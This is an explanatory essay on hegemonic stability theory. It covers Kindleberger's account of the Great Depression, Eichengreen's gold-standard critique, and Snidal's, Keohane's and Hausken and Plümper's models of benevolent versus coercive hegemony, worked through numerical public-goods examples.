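# Hegemonic stability theory: when a dominant power provides public goods and when it extracts rents

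## What is a hegemon, and what is it said to provide?

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that international openness and stability depend on a hegemon, a state with enough economic and military weight to shape the rules under which other states deal with one another. Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 inspired the theory. In both periods one state was well ahead of the rest and the world market expanded, while between the world wars, when no state took the lead, the world economy fell into depression. Supporters of the theory read this sequence as cause and effect. Robert Keohane, a political scientist, named the theory in 1980 and summarized it as the claim that dominance by a single country is "most conducive to the development of strong international regimes". Regimes are sets of rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow. If the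 theory is right, these rules should weaken as the hegemon declines.

The economist Charles Kindleberger made the argument in 1973, before it had a name, in a history of the Great Depression. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner soon produced their own versions. Benjamin Cohen recounts in *A Really Big Question*, a chapter on the history of the field, that Keohane did not accept the theory he had named. It caught on in the United States partly because the American share of world output had fallen from about a third in 1950 to less than a quarter by 1975, and scholars wanted to know what would follow. They have since argued about whether an open world economy needs a dominant state, and whether such a state would rather make the others pay.

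### Hegemony, size and empire

"Hegemony" comes from the Greek word for political leadership. According to Gilpin (1987), in *The Political Economy of International Relations*, some writers dislike the word's negative connotations, and Kindleberger preferred "leadership" or "responsibility".

Scholars usually start with a large economy when identifying a hegemon. Keohane looked for control over raw materials, capital and markets, and a competitive advantage in making highly valued goods. Russett, in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*, adds military and scientific resources. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, draws on the economics of firms to compare a hegemon to a dominant company, because each has significantly more power than any rival to influence prices and quantities.

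Resources are not the same as control, though. Holland had the leading economy of the seventeenth century, but Gilpin does not count it as a hegemon because its influence over other states was never comparable to that of Britain or the United States later on. Russett makes a similar distinction between a state's power base and its control over outcomes. He used it in the 1980s to dispute the common view that American hegemony was vanishing, arguing that the power base might have shrunk but American control over outcomes had not declined substantially.

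Accounts of the interwar years often describe them as a time without a hegemon, even though the United States by then had the means to lead and, in Kindleberger's view, lacked only the will. But if a state must be willing to lead to count as a hegemon, then hegemons lead by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. Defining a hegemon by its power alone leaves open how it will use that power.

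An empire has more control over other states than a hegemon does. The political scientist Michael Doyle defines empire as a relationship in which a dominant state controls both the internal and the external policy of a subordinate one. It can do so through its own officials or through local rulers who answer to it, as the Indian princes did under Britain. A hegemon leaves other governments in charge of their own policy. They set their own tariffs, run their own currencies, and can refuse the hegemon's terms, although refusing may hurt them. Nexon and Wright (2007) argue in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate* that divide and rule replaces the balancing found among independent states when relations are imperial, and that much depends on local intermediaries.

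A state can be both a hegemon and an empire, as Britain was. Lachmann, in *Hegemons, empires, and their elites*, notes that some hegemons relied heavily on their empires to sustain their hegemony. Lachmann adds that several states can hold empires at the same time, but only one can be the hegemon. France and Portugal had modern empires without being hegemons. Gilpin thinks a dominant state with no commitment to open markets is more likely to build an imperial system than a liberal one, and gives the Soviet bloc as an example.

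### The goods on offer

In the theory, a hegemon provides mostly economic goods. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, give a typical list. The hegemon leads in cutting trade barriers and keeps its market open in recessions. It supplies the currency that other countries use, provides liquidity in a crisis, manages exchange rates and invests in poorer regions. Gilpin adds a policing role, which includes preventing cheating and stopping states with monopoly power from exploiting others.

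Whether other countries can enjoy these things without contributing depends on what kind of goods they are. A public good is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut a user out, and non-rival, meaning that one user's consumption does not leave less for others. A pavement is an everyday example, and control of infectious disease is an international one. When some states stamp out an epidemic, a state that contributed nothing is safer too, and its safety does not reduce theirs. Public goods can be slow to provide even when everybody wants them. Kindleberger, whom Gilpin quotes, reckoned that it took eighty years to create the World Health Organization and get it working.

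An excludable good is one that the supplier can withhold from those who do not pay or comply. (If many members can share it, economists call it a club good.) The most important example here is access to a large state's home market, which a hegemon can open to friendly states and close to unfriendly ones. Gilpin observes that the United States has used access to its capital markets in the same way.

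Gilpin includes security among the international public goods but calls it a more debatable case than trade or currency. If a dominant power deters a general war, bystanders benefit along with its allies. A promise to defend a particular country is less clearly a public good, since the power can refuse the same promise to other states.

The trading system raises the same difficulty. Supporters of the theory treat open trade as a public good, citing the most-favoured-nation rule, under which a tariff cut for one country must extend to the others. But the rule is a policy that a state can abandon, and a state that can close its market to one country can also demand something in return for keeping it open. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, lists the public-goods premise among three assumptions that critics have attacked, although she thinks the critics overstate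 their case. Russett argued that the goods the United States supplied after 1945 were largely private ones that benefited the United States in particular.

### Free riding and the privileged group

Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it, and it does not require bad faith. Webb and Krasner explain that small and medium-sized countries know their own contributions will hardly affect whether the good is provided. Each therefore has reason to pursue its own interests and hope that others will contribute. When all of them reason this way, too little of the good is provided, even though they would all benefit from it.

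Gilpin describes two ways to fund a public good. An actor with enough at stake may pay a disproportionate share of the cost, or an agency may be able to force users to pay. Within a country, the government does this by collecting taxes. No government stands above states, so a hegemon has to cover the cost itself or force other states to contribute.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, calls a group "privileged" if a single member gains enough from a public good to supply it alone. Suppose a disease-control programme costs 100 and would bring ten equal countries a benefit of 20 each. The total benefit is 200, but no country will spend 100 to gain 20, and each is tempted to let the other nine pay. Suppose instead that one large country gets 110 of the same total benefit and nine small countries get 10 each. The large country can pay the whole 100 and still come out 10 ahead,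 so the programme goes forward and each small country gains 10 without paying.

This is the core of the case for a hegemon, but it depends on the numbers. If the large country's benefit were 90, it would not pay alone, however much larger it was than its neighbours.

### Benevolent and coercive hegemony

In the example, the large country pays for everything, though it might prefer not to. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory has two strands, one benevolent and one coercive, which differ on what the leading state does and what that means for everyone else.

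| | Benevolent hegemony | Coercive hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The hegemon bears a disproportionate share of the cost | The hegemon compels other states to contribute |
| Who gains | All participants | The hegemon gains most; other states may gain or lose on balance |
| Why others comply | The arrangement serves their interests at little cost to them | Refusal would cost them more than compliance, for instance in lost trade or investment |

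"Benevolent" describes who bears the cost, not the hegemon's motive. Kindleberger saw the United States as pursuing cosmopolitan goals, but Gilpin later said that he and Krasner had recast the same policy as serving the American national interest. The postwar record is consistent with that reading. Washington tolerated western European and Japanese departures from free trade, which was costly for American exporters, and Krasner argued that it did so to keep those regions within its sphere of influence. The large country in the example would also act out of self-interest if its benefit exceeded 100.

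Coercion does not necessarily leave the weaker states worse off. Suppose the large country makes each of the nine small ones contribute 5. That raises 45, and the large country pays the remaining 55. The small countries can no longer free-ride, but each is still 5 better off than it would be without the programme.

If the demand goes up to 12 each, the small countries pay 108 for a programme that costs 100, and each is 2 worse off than if the programme did not exist. The extra 8 is a rent, meaning a payment or concession above the cost of supplying the good, which the supplier obtains because the other side lacks a good alternative. A country that refuses to pay still benefits from disease control, so the large country cannot use the programme itself as a threat. It has to threaten to withhold something excludable, such as access to its market. If losing that access would cost a small country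 15, paying 12 is the smaller loss. A hegemon can therefore charge for a public good when it also controls excludable goods that other countries value.

Seigniorage, the profit from issuing money, is a less visible kind of rent. New money costs its issuer very little, but foreigners must give up goods or assets to get it. Gilpin writes that Britain used this privilege to its own advantage in the nineteenth century and that the United States did so much more in the twentieth. The issuer also provides a currency in which others can trade, so the same transaction can both provide a benefit and extract a rent.

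Most actual relationships are probably mixtures. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane describes hegemony as resting on asymmetrical cooperation, and he cites research in which threats combined with rewards produced cooperation more effectively than persuasion and good example alone. But Gilpin argues that a hegemon's position also depends on a general belief that its leadership is legitimate, and that the system weakens badly once other states see its conduct as self-serving. It also weakens if the hegemon's own citizens decide that foreigners are cheating.

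### Three separate questions

Writers on hegemony often run together three questions that have different answers.

Scholars disagree about whether an open and stable order needs a hegemon. Cohen writes that the crudest form of the theory makes hegemony both necessary and sufficient for stability. Keohane thinks that states with strong enough shared interests can create rules without a hegemon, and that existing rules are easier to maintain than to create, so an order may outlast the power that built it. In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline can even leave states collectively better off.

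A hegemon that is able to provide public goods will not necessarily do so. Gilpin argues that a liberal order also requires the hegemon to favour open markets and the other major powers to share an interest in them. The United States after the First World War is the standard example of a state that could have provided these goods but did not.

Whether the other states end up better off depends on what they pay and what they could have had otherwise. In the example, the small countries gain when they pay 5 and lose when they pay 12, although the large country runs the same programme in both cases. Knowing that the programme works is therefore not enough to tell whether they gain. Similarly, evidence that trade was open or money stable under a hegemon does not by itself show that weaker states gained.

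These questions now apply to the state that leads in artificial intelligence, because a large enough lead could add to its economic and military power. Access to the most capable AI systems is much easier to withhold than the benefits of disease control, so such a state would have more to charge for.

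## Why did Kindleberger think the world economy needs one stabilizer?

Kindleberger developed his argument from a single case, the Great Depression. He wrote *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), a narrative history, to explain why a recession that began much like others became so deep and lasted so long. He thought that an international economy needs some country to steady it after a large shock. Britain was willing but was too weak after the First World War, and the United States did not accept that the stability of other economies was its responsibility. Cohen, in *A Really Big Question*, quotes the line that made the book famous: "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

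Kindleberger first gave the stabilizer three jobs. It must keep its market open to distress goods, which producers have to sell at almost any price because their usual buyers have gone. It must supply countercyclical long-term loans, which increase when business is bad, or at least do not dry up. And it must lend quickly in a financial panic, when private lenders want only to get their money out. He later added managing exchange rates and coordinating national economic policies. Between 1928 and 1933 no country did any of these things reliably.

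### Loans and markets, 1928–30

Germany, Australia, Argentina and other countries depended on American loans in the 1920s. In 1928 the New York stock market boom pushed up interest rates and drew money away from foreign borrowers. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, puts new foreign bond issues at only $80 million in the third quarter of 1929. They recovered to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, after the crash had brought interest rates down, but most of this was borrowing that the boom had delayed. American lending soon fell again because the slump frightened lenders.

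Falling commodity prices did much to frighten lenders. Exporters often shipped goods to New York before they had a buyer, and dealers there bought them with bank credit. After the crash, the banks were busy sorting out loans to stockbrokers and cut off this credit. The prices of coffee, cocoa, copper, rubber, silk, tin and other goods fell by 10 to 25 percent. The countries that sold them then had less money to pay their debts, which made new loans to them look riskier.

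Kindleberger was not sure whether borrowers or lenders had pulled back, and he calls the process puzzling in a passage from his book reproduced in Credit Writedowns (2011). Interest rates fell quickly, which suggests that few people wanted to borrow, but lenders may also have turned borrowers away because they doubted that anyone could repay while prices were falling. The difference matters for his theory because a steadier lender could have kept sound loans going at little cost if New York's lenders were merely nervous or inexperienced, but the stabilizer would have had to lend at a loss if the loans were unsound.

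The United States also made its market harder to enter. Herbert Hoover promised help for farmers in his 1928 presidential campaign, and Congress began work on a tariff bill that soon covered industry too. Kindleberger (1990) writes in *Historical Economics* that lobbyists ended up setting the rates. Foreign governments lodged 34 formal protests and 1,028 American economists asked Hoover to veto the bill, but he signed the Smoot-Hawley tariff in June 1930. France and Italy had already retaliated in 1929, and Canada raised its duties on a quarter of its imports from the United States.

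"Unwilling" is perhaps too simple a word for the United States. Congress had exclusive authority over American tariffs from the Civil War up to Smoot-Hawley (Irwin 1998, *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements*), so a president could not have promised other countries an open market on his own.

The tariff probably did less direct damage than its reputation suggests. Kindleberger cites a Commerce Department study that could not detect its effect in the import statistics because the swings in prices and business activity were so much larger. Eichengreen, in a 1986 paper on the tariff, also found that its direct effects were small relative to the Depression. He thought any large effect must have come through the monetary system and the capital market. Falling prices also caused part of the measured rise in tariff rates. O'Brien, an economist at Lehigh University, explains that most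 of the duties were fixed sums, such as $1.125 per ton of pig iron, which became a larger share of the price as prices fell.

Kindleberger cared more about the signal. He wrote that the United States, by going ahead despite the protests, told the world it would not take responsibility for economic stability. That is plausible but much harder to test than an effect on imports.

The monthly imports of 75 countries fell from about $3.0 billion in January 1929 to about $1.0 billion in January 1933, according to League of Nations figures that Kindleberger reproduced as an inward spiral. Most of this decline came from falling prices, while the volume of goods traded fell by about a quarter.

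### The crisis of 1931

The failure to lend in a panic is Kindleberger's best evidence. On 11 May 1931 the Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, announced losses of 140 million schillings, or about $20 million. Depositors rushed to withdraw, and the Austrian central bank needed foreign currency to pay them. The Bank for International Settlements, which governments had set up the year before to handle German reparations, assembled a credit of about $14 million from eleven central banks. This took until the end of May, and the money was gone within a week. When Austria asked for more, France wanted it to give up a planned customs union with Germany first, and the Bank of England advanced about $7 million by itself to buy time.

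Although the sums were small, the panic spread in June and July to Germany, whose foreign creditors agreed to a standstill that froze their loans. Investors who could no longer get money out of Germany took it out of London instead, and Britain abandoned the gold standard on 21 September. Japan followed in December. Kindleberger attributes this to the lack of a lender of last resort, an institution that lends in a panic to stop it from spreading. The Bank for International Settlements was too new and too small. The Bank of England said it could lend no more to central Europe, and the United States and France, which could have lent more, did not yet see this as their job.

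The United States did take some action, though. In June Hoover proposed a one-year pause in payments of war debts and reparations. France held out for more than two weeks while the run on German banks continued. Kindleberger's followers can answer that a real leader would have acted sooner and provided cash. But the episode also shows that even a government trying to lead needed other governments to cooperate.

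### Exchange rates and coordination

The pound fell from $4.86 to a low of $3.25 by December 1931. This helped British exporters but hurt countries that kept their old exchange rates, because their goods became more expensive and they had to cut prices and wages to compete. Kindleberger describes the result as severe deflation in Germany, the United States and much of western Europe until June 1932. Britain then also imposed tariffs, which the economist John Maynard Keynes and several colleagues had recommended as an alternative to devaluing the pound. When Canada tried to raise the management of sterling before a 1932 imperial conference in Ottawa, Neville Chamberlain, the British finance minister, refused to give the dominions a say.

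Governments did try to coordinate. A League of Nations conference called for lower tariffs in 1927. Another met in February 1930 to negotiate a tariff truce, but by then other countries were already retaliating against the American bill. In June 1932 the Netherlands, Belgium and the Scandinavian countries agreed to cut tariffs on one another's goods by 10 percent a year for five years. Britain objected that this would violate the most-favoured-nation rule, although it was preparing to discriminate in favour of its empire. In July 1933 President Roosevelt, who had just taken the dollar off gold, rejected a plan to stabilize currencies, which in effect ended the World Economic Conference in London.

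### Why not a committee?

Kindleberger thought these governments would not share the work of stabilization, even though all of them would have gained from a calmer world economy. Part of his reasoning was the free-rider problem, which only a privileged group in Olson's sense escapes. He also had more practical reasons.

One reason is that a lender of last resort may have to act within hours, and Kindleberger thought that even the International Monetary Fund, created in 1944, takes too long to decide. The Austrian credit took almost three weeks. Another reason is that countries can easily avoid a shared responsibility. If three countries could each rescue a bank, each can wait for the other two or attach conditions, as France did. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1973 review of the book, quoted his remark that France was "not quite big enough to have responsibility forced on it", though it was big enough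 for its obstruction to do harm.

Kindleberger thought cooperation still had some value. From 1961 the main central banks could borrow one another's currencies at short notice through swap lines, and he considered this arrangement ideal for a currency crisis. But he thought the strong-currency central banks had to lead it, and that it could fail if markets saw one of them holding back. The Federal Reserve has since used dollar swap lines in global crises. Tavlas, writing in 2024, lists this use among the subjects on which economists have returned to Kindleberger's work.

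Kindleberger wanted final responsibility for stabilizing the world economy to rest in one place, though not necessarily with a state. At the end of his 1973 book, he hoped for international institutions with real authority, including a world central bank, but thought them unlikely. In practice, only a dominant country could take on that responsibility.

Kindleberger's case against committees relies heavily on a decade in which the members were quarrelling over war debts and reparations. Clarke describes how American, British, French and German central bankers worked together from 1924 to restore financial stability, but failed in the crisis of 1931. This could mean that cooperation fails without a leader, or that these particular governments disagreed about too much.

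### Leadership and exploitation

Kindleberger knew that a country strong enough to stabilize the world economy could also exploit it, and he took up the problem in "Dominance and Leadership in the International Economy" (1981). Following the French economist François Perroux, he said that one country dominates another when the second has to take account of what the first does, while the first can ignore the second. A leader, by contrast, persuades others to follow a course that may not suit their short-term interests and, in Kindleberger's account, carries more than its share of the costs. He accepted that exploitation happens, but he worried more about a world with too little power, where every country hopes to free ride and none takes charge.

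This view owes a good deal to his career. He worked at the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the 1930s. He told McKinzie (1977), in *Charles P. Kindleberger Oral History Interview*, that he joined the Bank for International Settlements in 1939 and left after the fall of Paris. After the war he ran the State Department's office for German and Austrian economic affairs. Early in 1947 he and two other young economists drafted a European recovery proposal that contributed to the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to western Europe. He later helped estimate what the sixteen recipient countries needed. Cohen even calls the theory the Marshall Plan writ large.

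Meardon (2014), in *On Kindleberger and hegemony*, traces the idea to the same years and emphasizes the West German currency reform of 1948, which Kindleberger observed and indirectly took part in. In his eighties, Kindleberger wrote an essay about the reform with F. Taylor Ostrander, a friend who had also been involved. Meardon reads the essay as an attempt to reclaim the theory from the scholars who had developed it since the 1970s.

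The Marshall Plan shows that a dominant state can pay for other countries' recovery, but it is a favourable case because the United States also wanted to keep western Europe out of the Soviet orbit. We cannot tell whether a dominant state will choose leadership or exploitation just by defining them as different things. Kindleberger explained what a stabilizer should do and what happened when no country did it. He said much less about why a stabilizer would keep doing it, or what would stop it from charging other countries for the service.

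### The gold standard as the culprit

In *Golden Fetters*, the main rival account, Eichengreen (1992) argues that the gold standard was largely to blame for the collapse of the world economy, and that the lack of a hegemon was not the cause.

Under a gold standard, a central bank promises to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. If it sets interest rates lower than its neighbours do, investors move their money abroad and gold leaves the country, so it has to raise rates again to keep its promise. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1928 to restrain the stock market, other central banks had to follow or lose gold, and a problem that began in New York spread to other countries. Later the same promise kept central banks from fighting the slump. If one created money to rescue failing banks, it gave investors reason to expect devaluation, and they withdrew even more.

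If every central bank had loosened credit together, none would have lost much gold to the others. But that required cooperation, and the war had left governments divided over debts, reparations and economic doctrine.

It had also damaged credibility, by which Eichengreen means investors' confidence that a government will put defending its currency above all other goals. Investors with this confidence buy a weak currency because they expect it to recover, and their buying helps it recover. He thinks this confidence and loans between central banks did more than British dominance to hold up the pre-1914 gold standard. By the 1920s more workers could vote and unemployment had become a political issue. Investors could no longer assume that a government would put gold ahead of jobs, so they sold weak currencies, which weakened them further.

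The timing of recovery supports Eichengreen. By Kindleberger's own account, the gold-bloc countries, led by France, stayed in depression until they gave up their old parities, Belgium in 1935 and the rest in September 1936. Germany began to recover in 1932 without formally devaluing, but it had already restricted the exchange of marks for gold or foreign currency.

Eichengreen also explains why the Federal Reserve allowed thousands of American banks to fail, which the idea of an unwilling hegemon cannot. Indifference to foreigners might explain the Fed's inaction over Vienna, but hardly its inaction at home. Fear for the gold standard, or bad economic doctrine, could explain both.

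Kindleberger explains the spring of 1931 better than Eichengreen does. The Austrian rescue was cheap and several countries could afford it, yet it arrived late and with conditions attached. Saying that cooperation failed doesn't quite explain this, since Kindleberger's point was that cooperation fails when nobody is in charge. The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Eichengreen accepts that in calm periods before 1914 other central banks followed the Bank of England's lead. In their new preface to *The World in Depression* (2012), he and Bradford DeLong stress the damage done in Europe because no government or central bank was able to lead.

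### Could a willing leader tied to gold have stopped the slump?

The United States could probably have contained the Austrian crisis if it had been willing. It held more than $4 billion in gold, around two-fifths of the world's monetary gold, and the Creditanstalt had lost $20 million. Germany would have been harder to help because the head of its central bank sought about $1 billion in July 1931, and much of any loan would have gone straight to creditors who wanted to withdraw their money. Still, a large and early commitment might have persuaded some of them to keep it in Germany.

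To stop the worldwide fall in prices, the United States would have had to keep credit cheap for years, which had drawbacks at home under the gold standard. The Federal Reserve had already kept interest rates low in the 1920s, partly to support European currencies. Hoover later blamed this policy for the stock market bubble and, according to American Heritage's *big picture great depression*, called the head of the New York Fed a "mental annex of Europe". In October 1931, after Britain left the gold standard, investors began to exchange dollars for gold as well. The New York Fed raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, from 1.5 to 3.5 percent in the middle of a banking crisis.

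Economists disagree about whether the gold standard really constrained the United States. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Christina Romer (2006) studied the spring of 1932, when the Federal Reserve bought about $1 billion of government bonds, and found no sign in the currency markets that investors expected a devaluation. If they are right, the United States had more room to expand than it used, which strengthens Kindleberger's complaint that it was unwilling to act as stabilizer. But American expansion alone would not have freed countries with little gold to expand too, and France, which held about a quarter of the world's gold by 1932, could have kept absorbing more. Eichengreen argues more generally that when a hegemon stabilizes the system, it tends to weaken its ability to do so later.

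A willing leader could probably have prevented the worst of the 1931 panic and shortened the slump. To end the slump while keeping the gold standard, the United States would also have needed France and the other large holders of gold to expand credit at the same time.

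## Does the argument need a single power, and a benevolent one?

Kindleberger left open why a stabilizer would keep paying for something that other countries enjoy, and what would stop it from charging them. Duncan Snidal took up both problems in "The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory" (1985). Snidal thought the theory was appealing because it implied that the strong state pays and everybody gains. He separated the theory's benevolent strand from its coercive one, and argued that even a public good may not need a single dominant supplier.

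### One programme, paid for in different ways

Suppose another disease-control programme costs 30 and is worth 100 to all states together. The states form a privileged group because the largest receives 40 of the 100, so it gains 10 even if it pays the whole cost. The others then receive 60 for nothing. In this benevolent version the weak do better than the strong, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

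In the coercive version, if the large state taxes the others 50, it gets 40 from the programme and 50 in tax and spends 30, for a net gain of 60. The others keep 10 of the 60 they get from the programme. If the tax were above 60, they would be better off with no programme. The table gives each side's net gain.

| What happens | Largest state | Other states | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| It receives 40 and pays alone | 10 | 60 | 70 |
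| It receives 40 and taxes the others 30 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| It receives 40 and taxes the others 50 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| It receives 40 and taxes the others 70 | 80 | −10 | 70 |
| It receives 25 and nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It receives 25 and splits the cost equally with a partner | 10 | 60 | 70 |

The world gains 70 whenever the programme goes ahead, and only the division of that gain changes. A tax of 30 would cover the cost, so a tax of 50 gives the large state a rent of 20. The others, taken together, are still better off than without the programme.

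That is weaker than saying that everyone benefits, because some countries can lose even though the others' combined gain is 10. A country that gets 2 from the programme and has to pay 5 would be better off without it. Comparing the programme with no programme at all also favours the hegemon. The other states value the programme at 60 and it costs 30, so they would keep 30 if they could organize it themselves, and a tax of 50 is a good deal for them only if they can't.

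### Why would a coercive hegemon supply anything?

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin describes a hegemon that enforces an order to serve its own interests and can make weaker states help pay for it. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, compares this hegemon to a government that collects taxes and provides public goods but distributes the benefits in its own favour. Kindleberger worried that a strong state would refuse to pay, but Gilpin's hegemon has a motive to act, so weaker states have to worry instead about how much it will charge them.

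Snidal remarked in a footnote that it was not entirely clear why such a hegemon would provide the good. Suppose the large state can collect 50 by threats alone. It has 50 without the programme and 60 with it, so it still runs the programme. But if its own benefit from the programme is only 25, it would do better to supply nothing, because it has 50 if it just takes the money and 45 if it also runs the programme.

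A coercive hegemon in that position needs another reason to provide the good. One possible reason is that the weaker states can pay only if the programme keeps them healthy and productive. Gilpin's answer is that public goods help make the hegemon's dominance acceptable. If that is its aim, it has to keep the tax below the 60 that the others gain.

Lanoszka doubts that this amounts to legitimacy. A state may pay because it fears punishment, or because it still benefits overall, without accepting that the hegemon has any right to charge. Lanoszka also doubts that "benevolent" and "coercive" are useful labels. When a weak state agrees to what a much stronger one wants, it's hard to tell consent from fear. Every government, including democratic ones, also collects taxes under threat of a penalty. Lanoszka would ask instead whether the dominant state supervises the others' policy choices and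 decides their status.

Whether a hegemon leaves its neighbours free to set their own policies is a good question, but it is separate from how much the hegemon charges them. A hegemon could leave their policies alone and charge them 70, or interfere constantly and charge them nothing.

### The two assumptions

Both versions of the theory, Snidal argued, have to assume that the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively.

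If the supplier could exclude users, it could sell access, and each user would have a reason to pay. The supplier would then not need to be a state large enough to cover the whole cost or strong enough to tax the others. Since much of what a hegemon offers is excludable, Snidal thought the assumption that users cannot be excluded limited the range of issues the theory can explain.

The assumption about collective action matters more because, if it fails, the theory may be wrong even about genuine public goods. Olson's pessimism applied mainly to large groups, in which nobody notices whether one member contributes. International politics often involves a few large states that deal with one another repeatedly and can see who has contributed. Snidal thought these states could often cooperate, and he saw hegemonic stability as only a special case of international cooperation.

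### When the largest state declines

Suppose the large state's share of the benefit falls from 40 to 25, while another state's share rises to 20. The programme still costs 30. The former hegemon would now lose 5 by paying alone, so it stops paying. On the simplest reading of hegemonic stability theory, the programme then ends and everybody loses.

But the two largest states together receive 45 from a programme that costs 30. They form a k-group, the smallest set of states that would gain by supplying the good together even if nobody else paid. Here k is two; Olson's privileged group is the case where k is one. If each pays 15, the former hegemon nets 10, its partner nets 5, and the rest of the world receives the remaining 55 without paying.

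Decline also changes who can free-ride. While the hegemon received 40, it could not credibly threaten to stop paying, because it would have lost 10 by stopping. Its future partner knew this and had no reason to contribute. When the hegemon's share falls to 25, the threat becomes credible, and the partner, previously the biggest free rider, has to contribute or lose a programme worth 20 to it. The smaller states can still free-ride.

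Snidal's models also show that after a hegemon declines, states may be collectively better off than at the height of its power, and may divide the gains more fairly. The division becomes fairer, for example, if the hegemon had been taxing the others 50. Under its rule they kept 10, but once the two largest states share the cost, the partner and the smaller states together get 60.

The collective gain arises only if the size of the programme can vary. An extension might cost another 30 and bring another 70 in benefits, divided in the same proportions as before. A hegemon with 40 percent of the benefits would get 28 from the extension and would not build it alone. Two states with 45 percent between them would get 31.5, so they could gain by building it together. The world's total gain would rise from 70 to 110. This improvement comes from joint action rather than from decline, because the old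 hegemon could also have looked for a partner. Decline helps by ending an arrangement in which one state pays for everything and alone decides how much to supply.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but they considered his defence of this claim ill-founded. They supported it with a different model, in which the hegemon itself may gain from its decline, along with the small states.

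This is possible in the example too. The former hegemon gains from any deal in which it pays less than 25, and its partner from any deal in which it pays less than 20. If the former hegemon bargains well and pays only 12, it nets 13, which is more than the 10 it netted when it was dominant and paid alone. But if it had been taxing the others, its net gain would fall from 60 to 13. A benevolent hegemon might therefore accept its decline fairly calmly, while a coercive one has more reason to resist because it has much more to lose.

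### Disputes over who should pay

A deal that would benefit both states can still fail. If the former hegemon will pay no more than 12 and its partner no more than 13, they are 5 short of the cost of 30 and the programme ends. More potential partners can make agreement harder. Suppose a third state receives a benefit of 15. Any two of the three could now cover the cost, including the two that were never dominant, so each would prefer to be left out and benefit without paying.

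*Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) models this kind of dispute among the United States, the European Community and Japan. The United States can pay for a public good alone, or any two of the three can share the cost. Each player's benefit depends on the size of its economy. In 1960 the benefits are 5 for the United States, 3.5 for the Community and 0.5 for Japan. By 1975 the American benefit has fallen to 4 and the Japanese benefit has risen to 1.5. The good costs 4.2, and two players who share the cost spend a total of 2.4 more on coordination, so each pays 3.3. Their net gains are as follows.

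| Who pays | United States | European Community | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960: United States alone | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1960: United States and Community | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1975: United States alone | −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1975: United States and Community | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In 1960, sharing the cost and having the United States pay alone are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The United States would prefer to share, but the Community would much rather let it pay alone, and can wait because the United States still gains by doing so. By 1975 the United States loses by paying alone. Sharing is still an equilibrium, but now so is the outcome in which nobody pays and everyone gets nothing.

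Hausken and Plümper estimate that around 1968 it stopped being worthwhile for the United States to provide public goods by itself. In their account, the Europeans hoped in the early 1970s that the United States would carry on, but it stopped leading, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. The main economies began to share leadership around 1975.

The story is plausible, but the model does not prove it. Hausken and Plümper chose the costs themselves and admit that measuring them exactly may be impossible. With different costs, the turning point would come earlier or later. They also treat western Europe as a single player in 1960, which is doubtful. Their model predicts that Japan would be much more reluctant to lead than it was, and they suggest that pressure from the United States may explain the difference.

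Their result also gives less reason for optimism about decline than Snidal's. In 1975 the three players would gain 4.8 in total if the United States provided the good alone, but they gain only 2.4 when it shares the task with the Community, because coordination uses up the rest. Whether decline leaves states better off as a group depends on whether they supply more of the good by acting jointly, and on how much of the benefit coordination uses up.

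Governments argue over small differences in shares. Hausken and Plümper cite the journalist Yoichi Funabashi's account of plans in the 1980s for the leading economies to intervene together in currency markets. A first draft assigned 25 percent of the intervention to the United States, 25 percent to Japan and 50 percent to the European Community. A compromise changed the shares to 30, 30 and 40 percent.

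In the same model, a hegemon is benevolent when coercion would take more money and effort than the contributions it could extract are worth. Suppose it can force one follower to pay a third of a programme that costs 30. Under Hausken and Plümper's rule for sharing costs, this is worthwhile only if coercion adds less than 15 to the total bill. If it adds more, the hegemon does better to pay for everything itself. It is still acting out of self-interest, and would start to charge followers if coercion became cheap enough.

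Hausken and Plümper assume that followers always do better by complying and that the hegemon collects no more than part of the cost. Their model therefore explains why a hegemon might demand a contribution, but not how much more than the cost it would demand if it could.

### What institutions add

States that want to share a cost must agree on who pays what, check that the others have paid, and renegotiate when circumstances change. Economists call the time and money this takes transaction costs. In the earlier example, the two largest states together gain 15, before these costs, by sharing the cost of the programme. If their transaction costs are 18, they will not make a deal. If an existing organization with settled procedures reduces those costs to 5, they gain 10 and the programme goes ahead.

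Keohane built *After Hegemony* (1984) on this idea. He owed it partly to Kindleberger, whom he heard speak about transaction costs, risk and uncertainty at a conference in Minnesota in the late 1970s. In an earlier article, *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), Keohane objected that hegemonic stability theory explains only the supply of international rules and ignores why states want them. As a result, he argued, it could not explain why rules often change long after power has shifted, why some institutions last longer than others in the same field, or why there were far more international regimes in the 1980s than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly the hegemon.

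In Keohane's view, regimes are more like contracts than governments. They rarely enforce their own rules, which states often bend or renegotiate. Regimes are useful because they help governments predict one another's behavior and settle new problems without starting from scratch.

Institutions also make cheating riskier. Suppose the partner in the example skips its payment of 15 for one year and the former hegemon covers the gap. The partner saves 15, but if this ends the arrangement, it loses its net gain of 5 in every later year. Cheating is worthwhile only if the partner cares little about what happens more than three years ahead. An institution that reports missed payments quickly makes it harder to cheat unnoticed for long.

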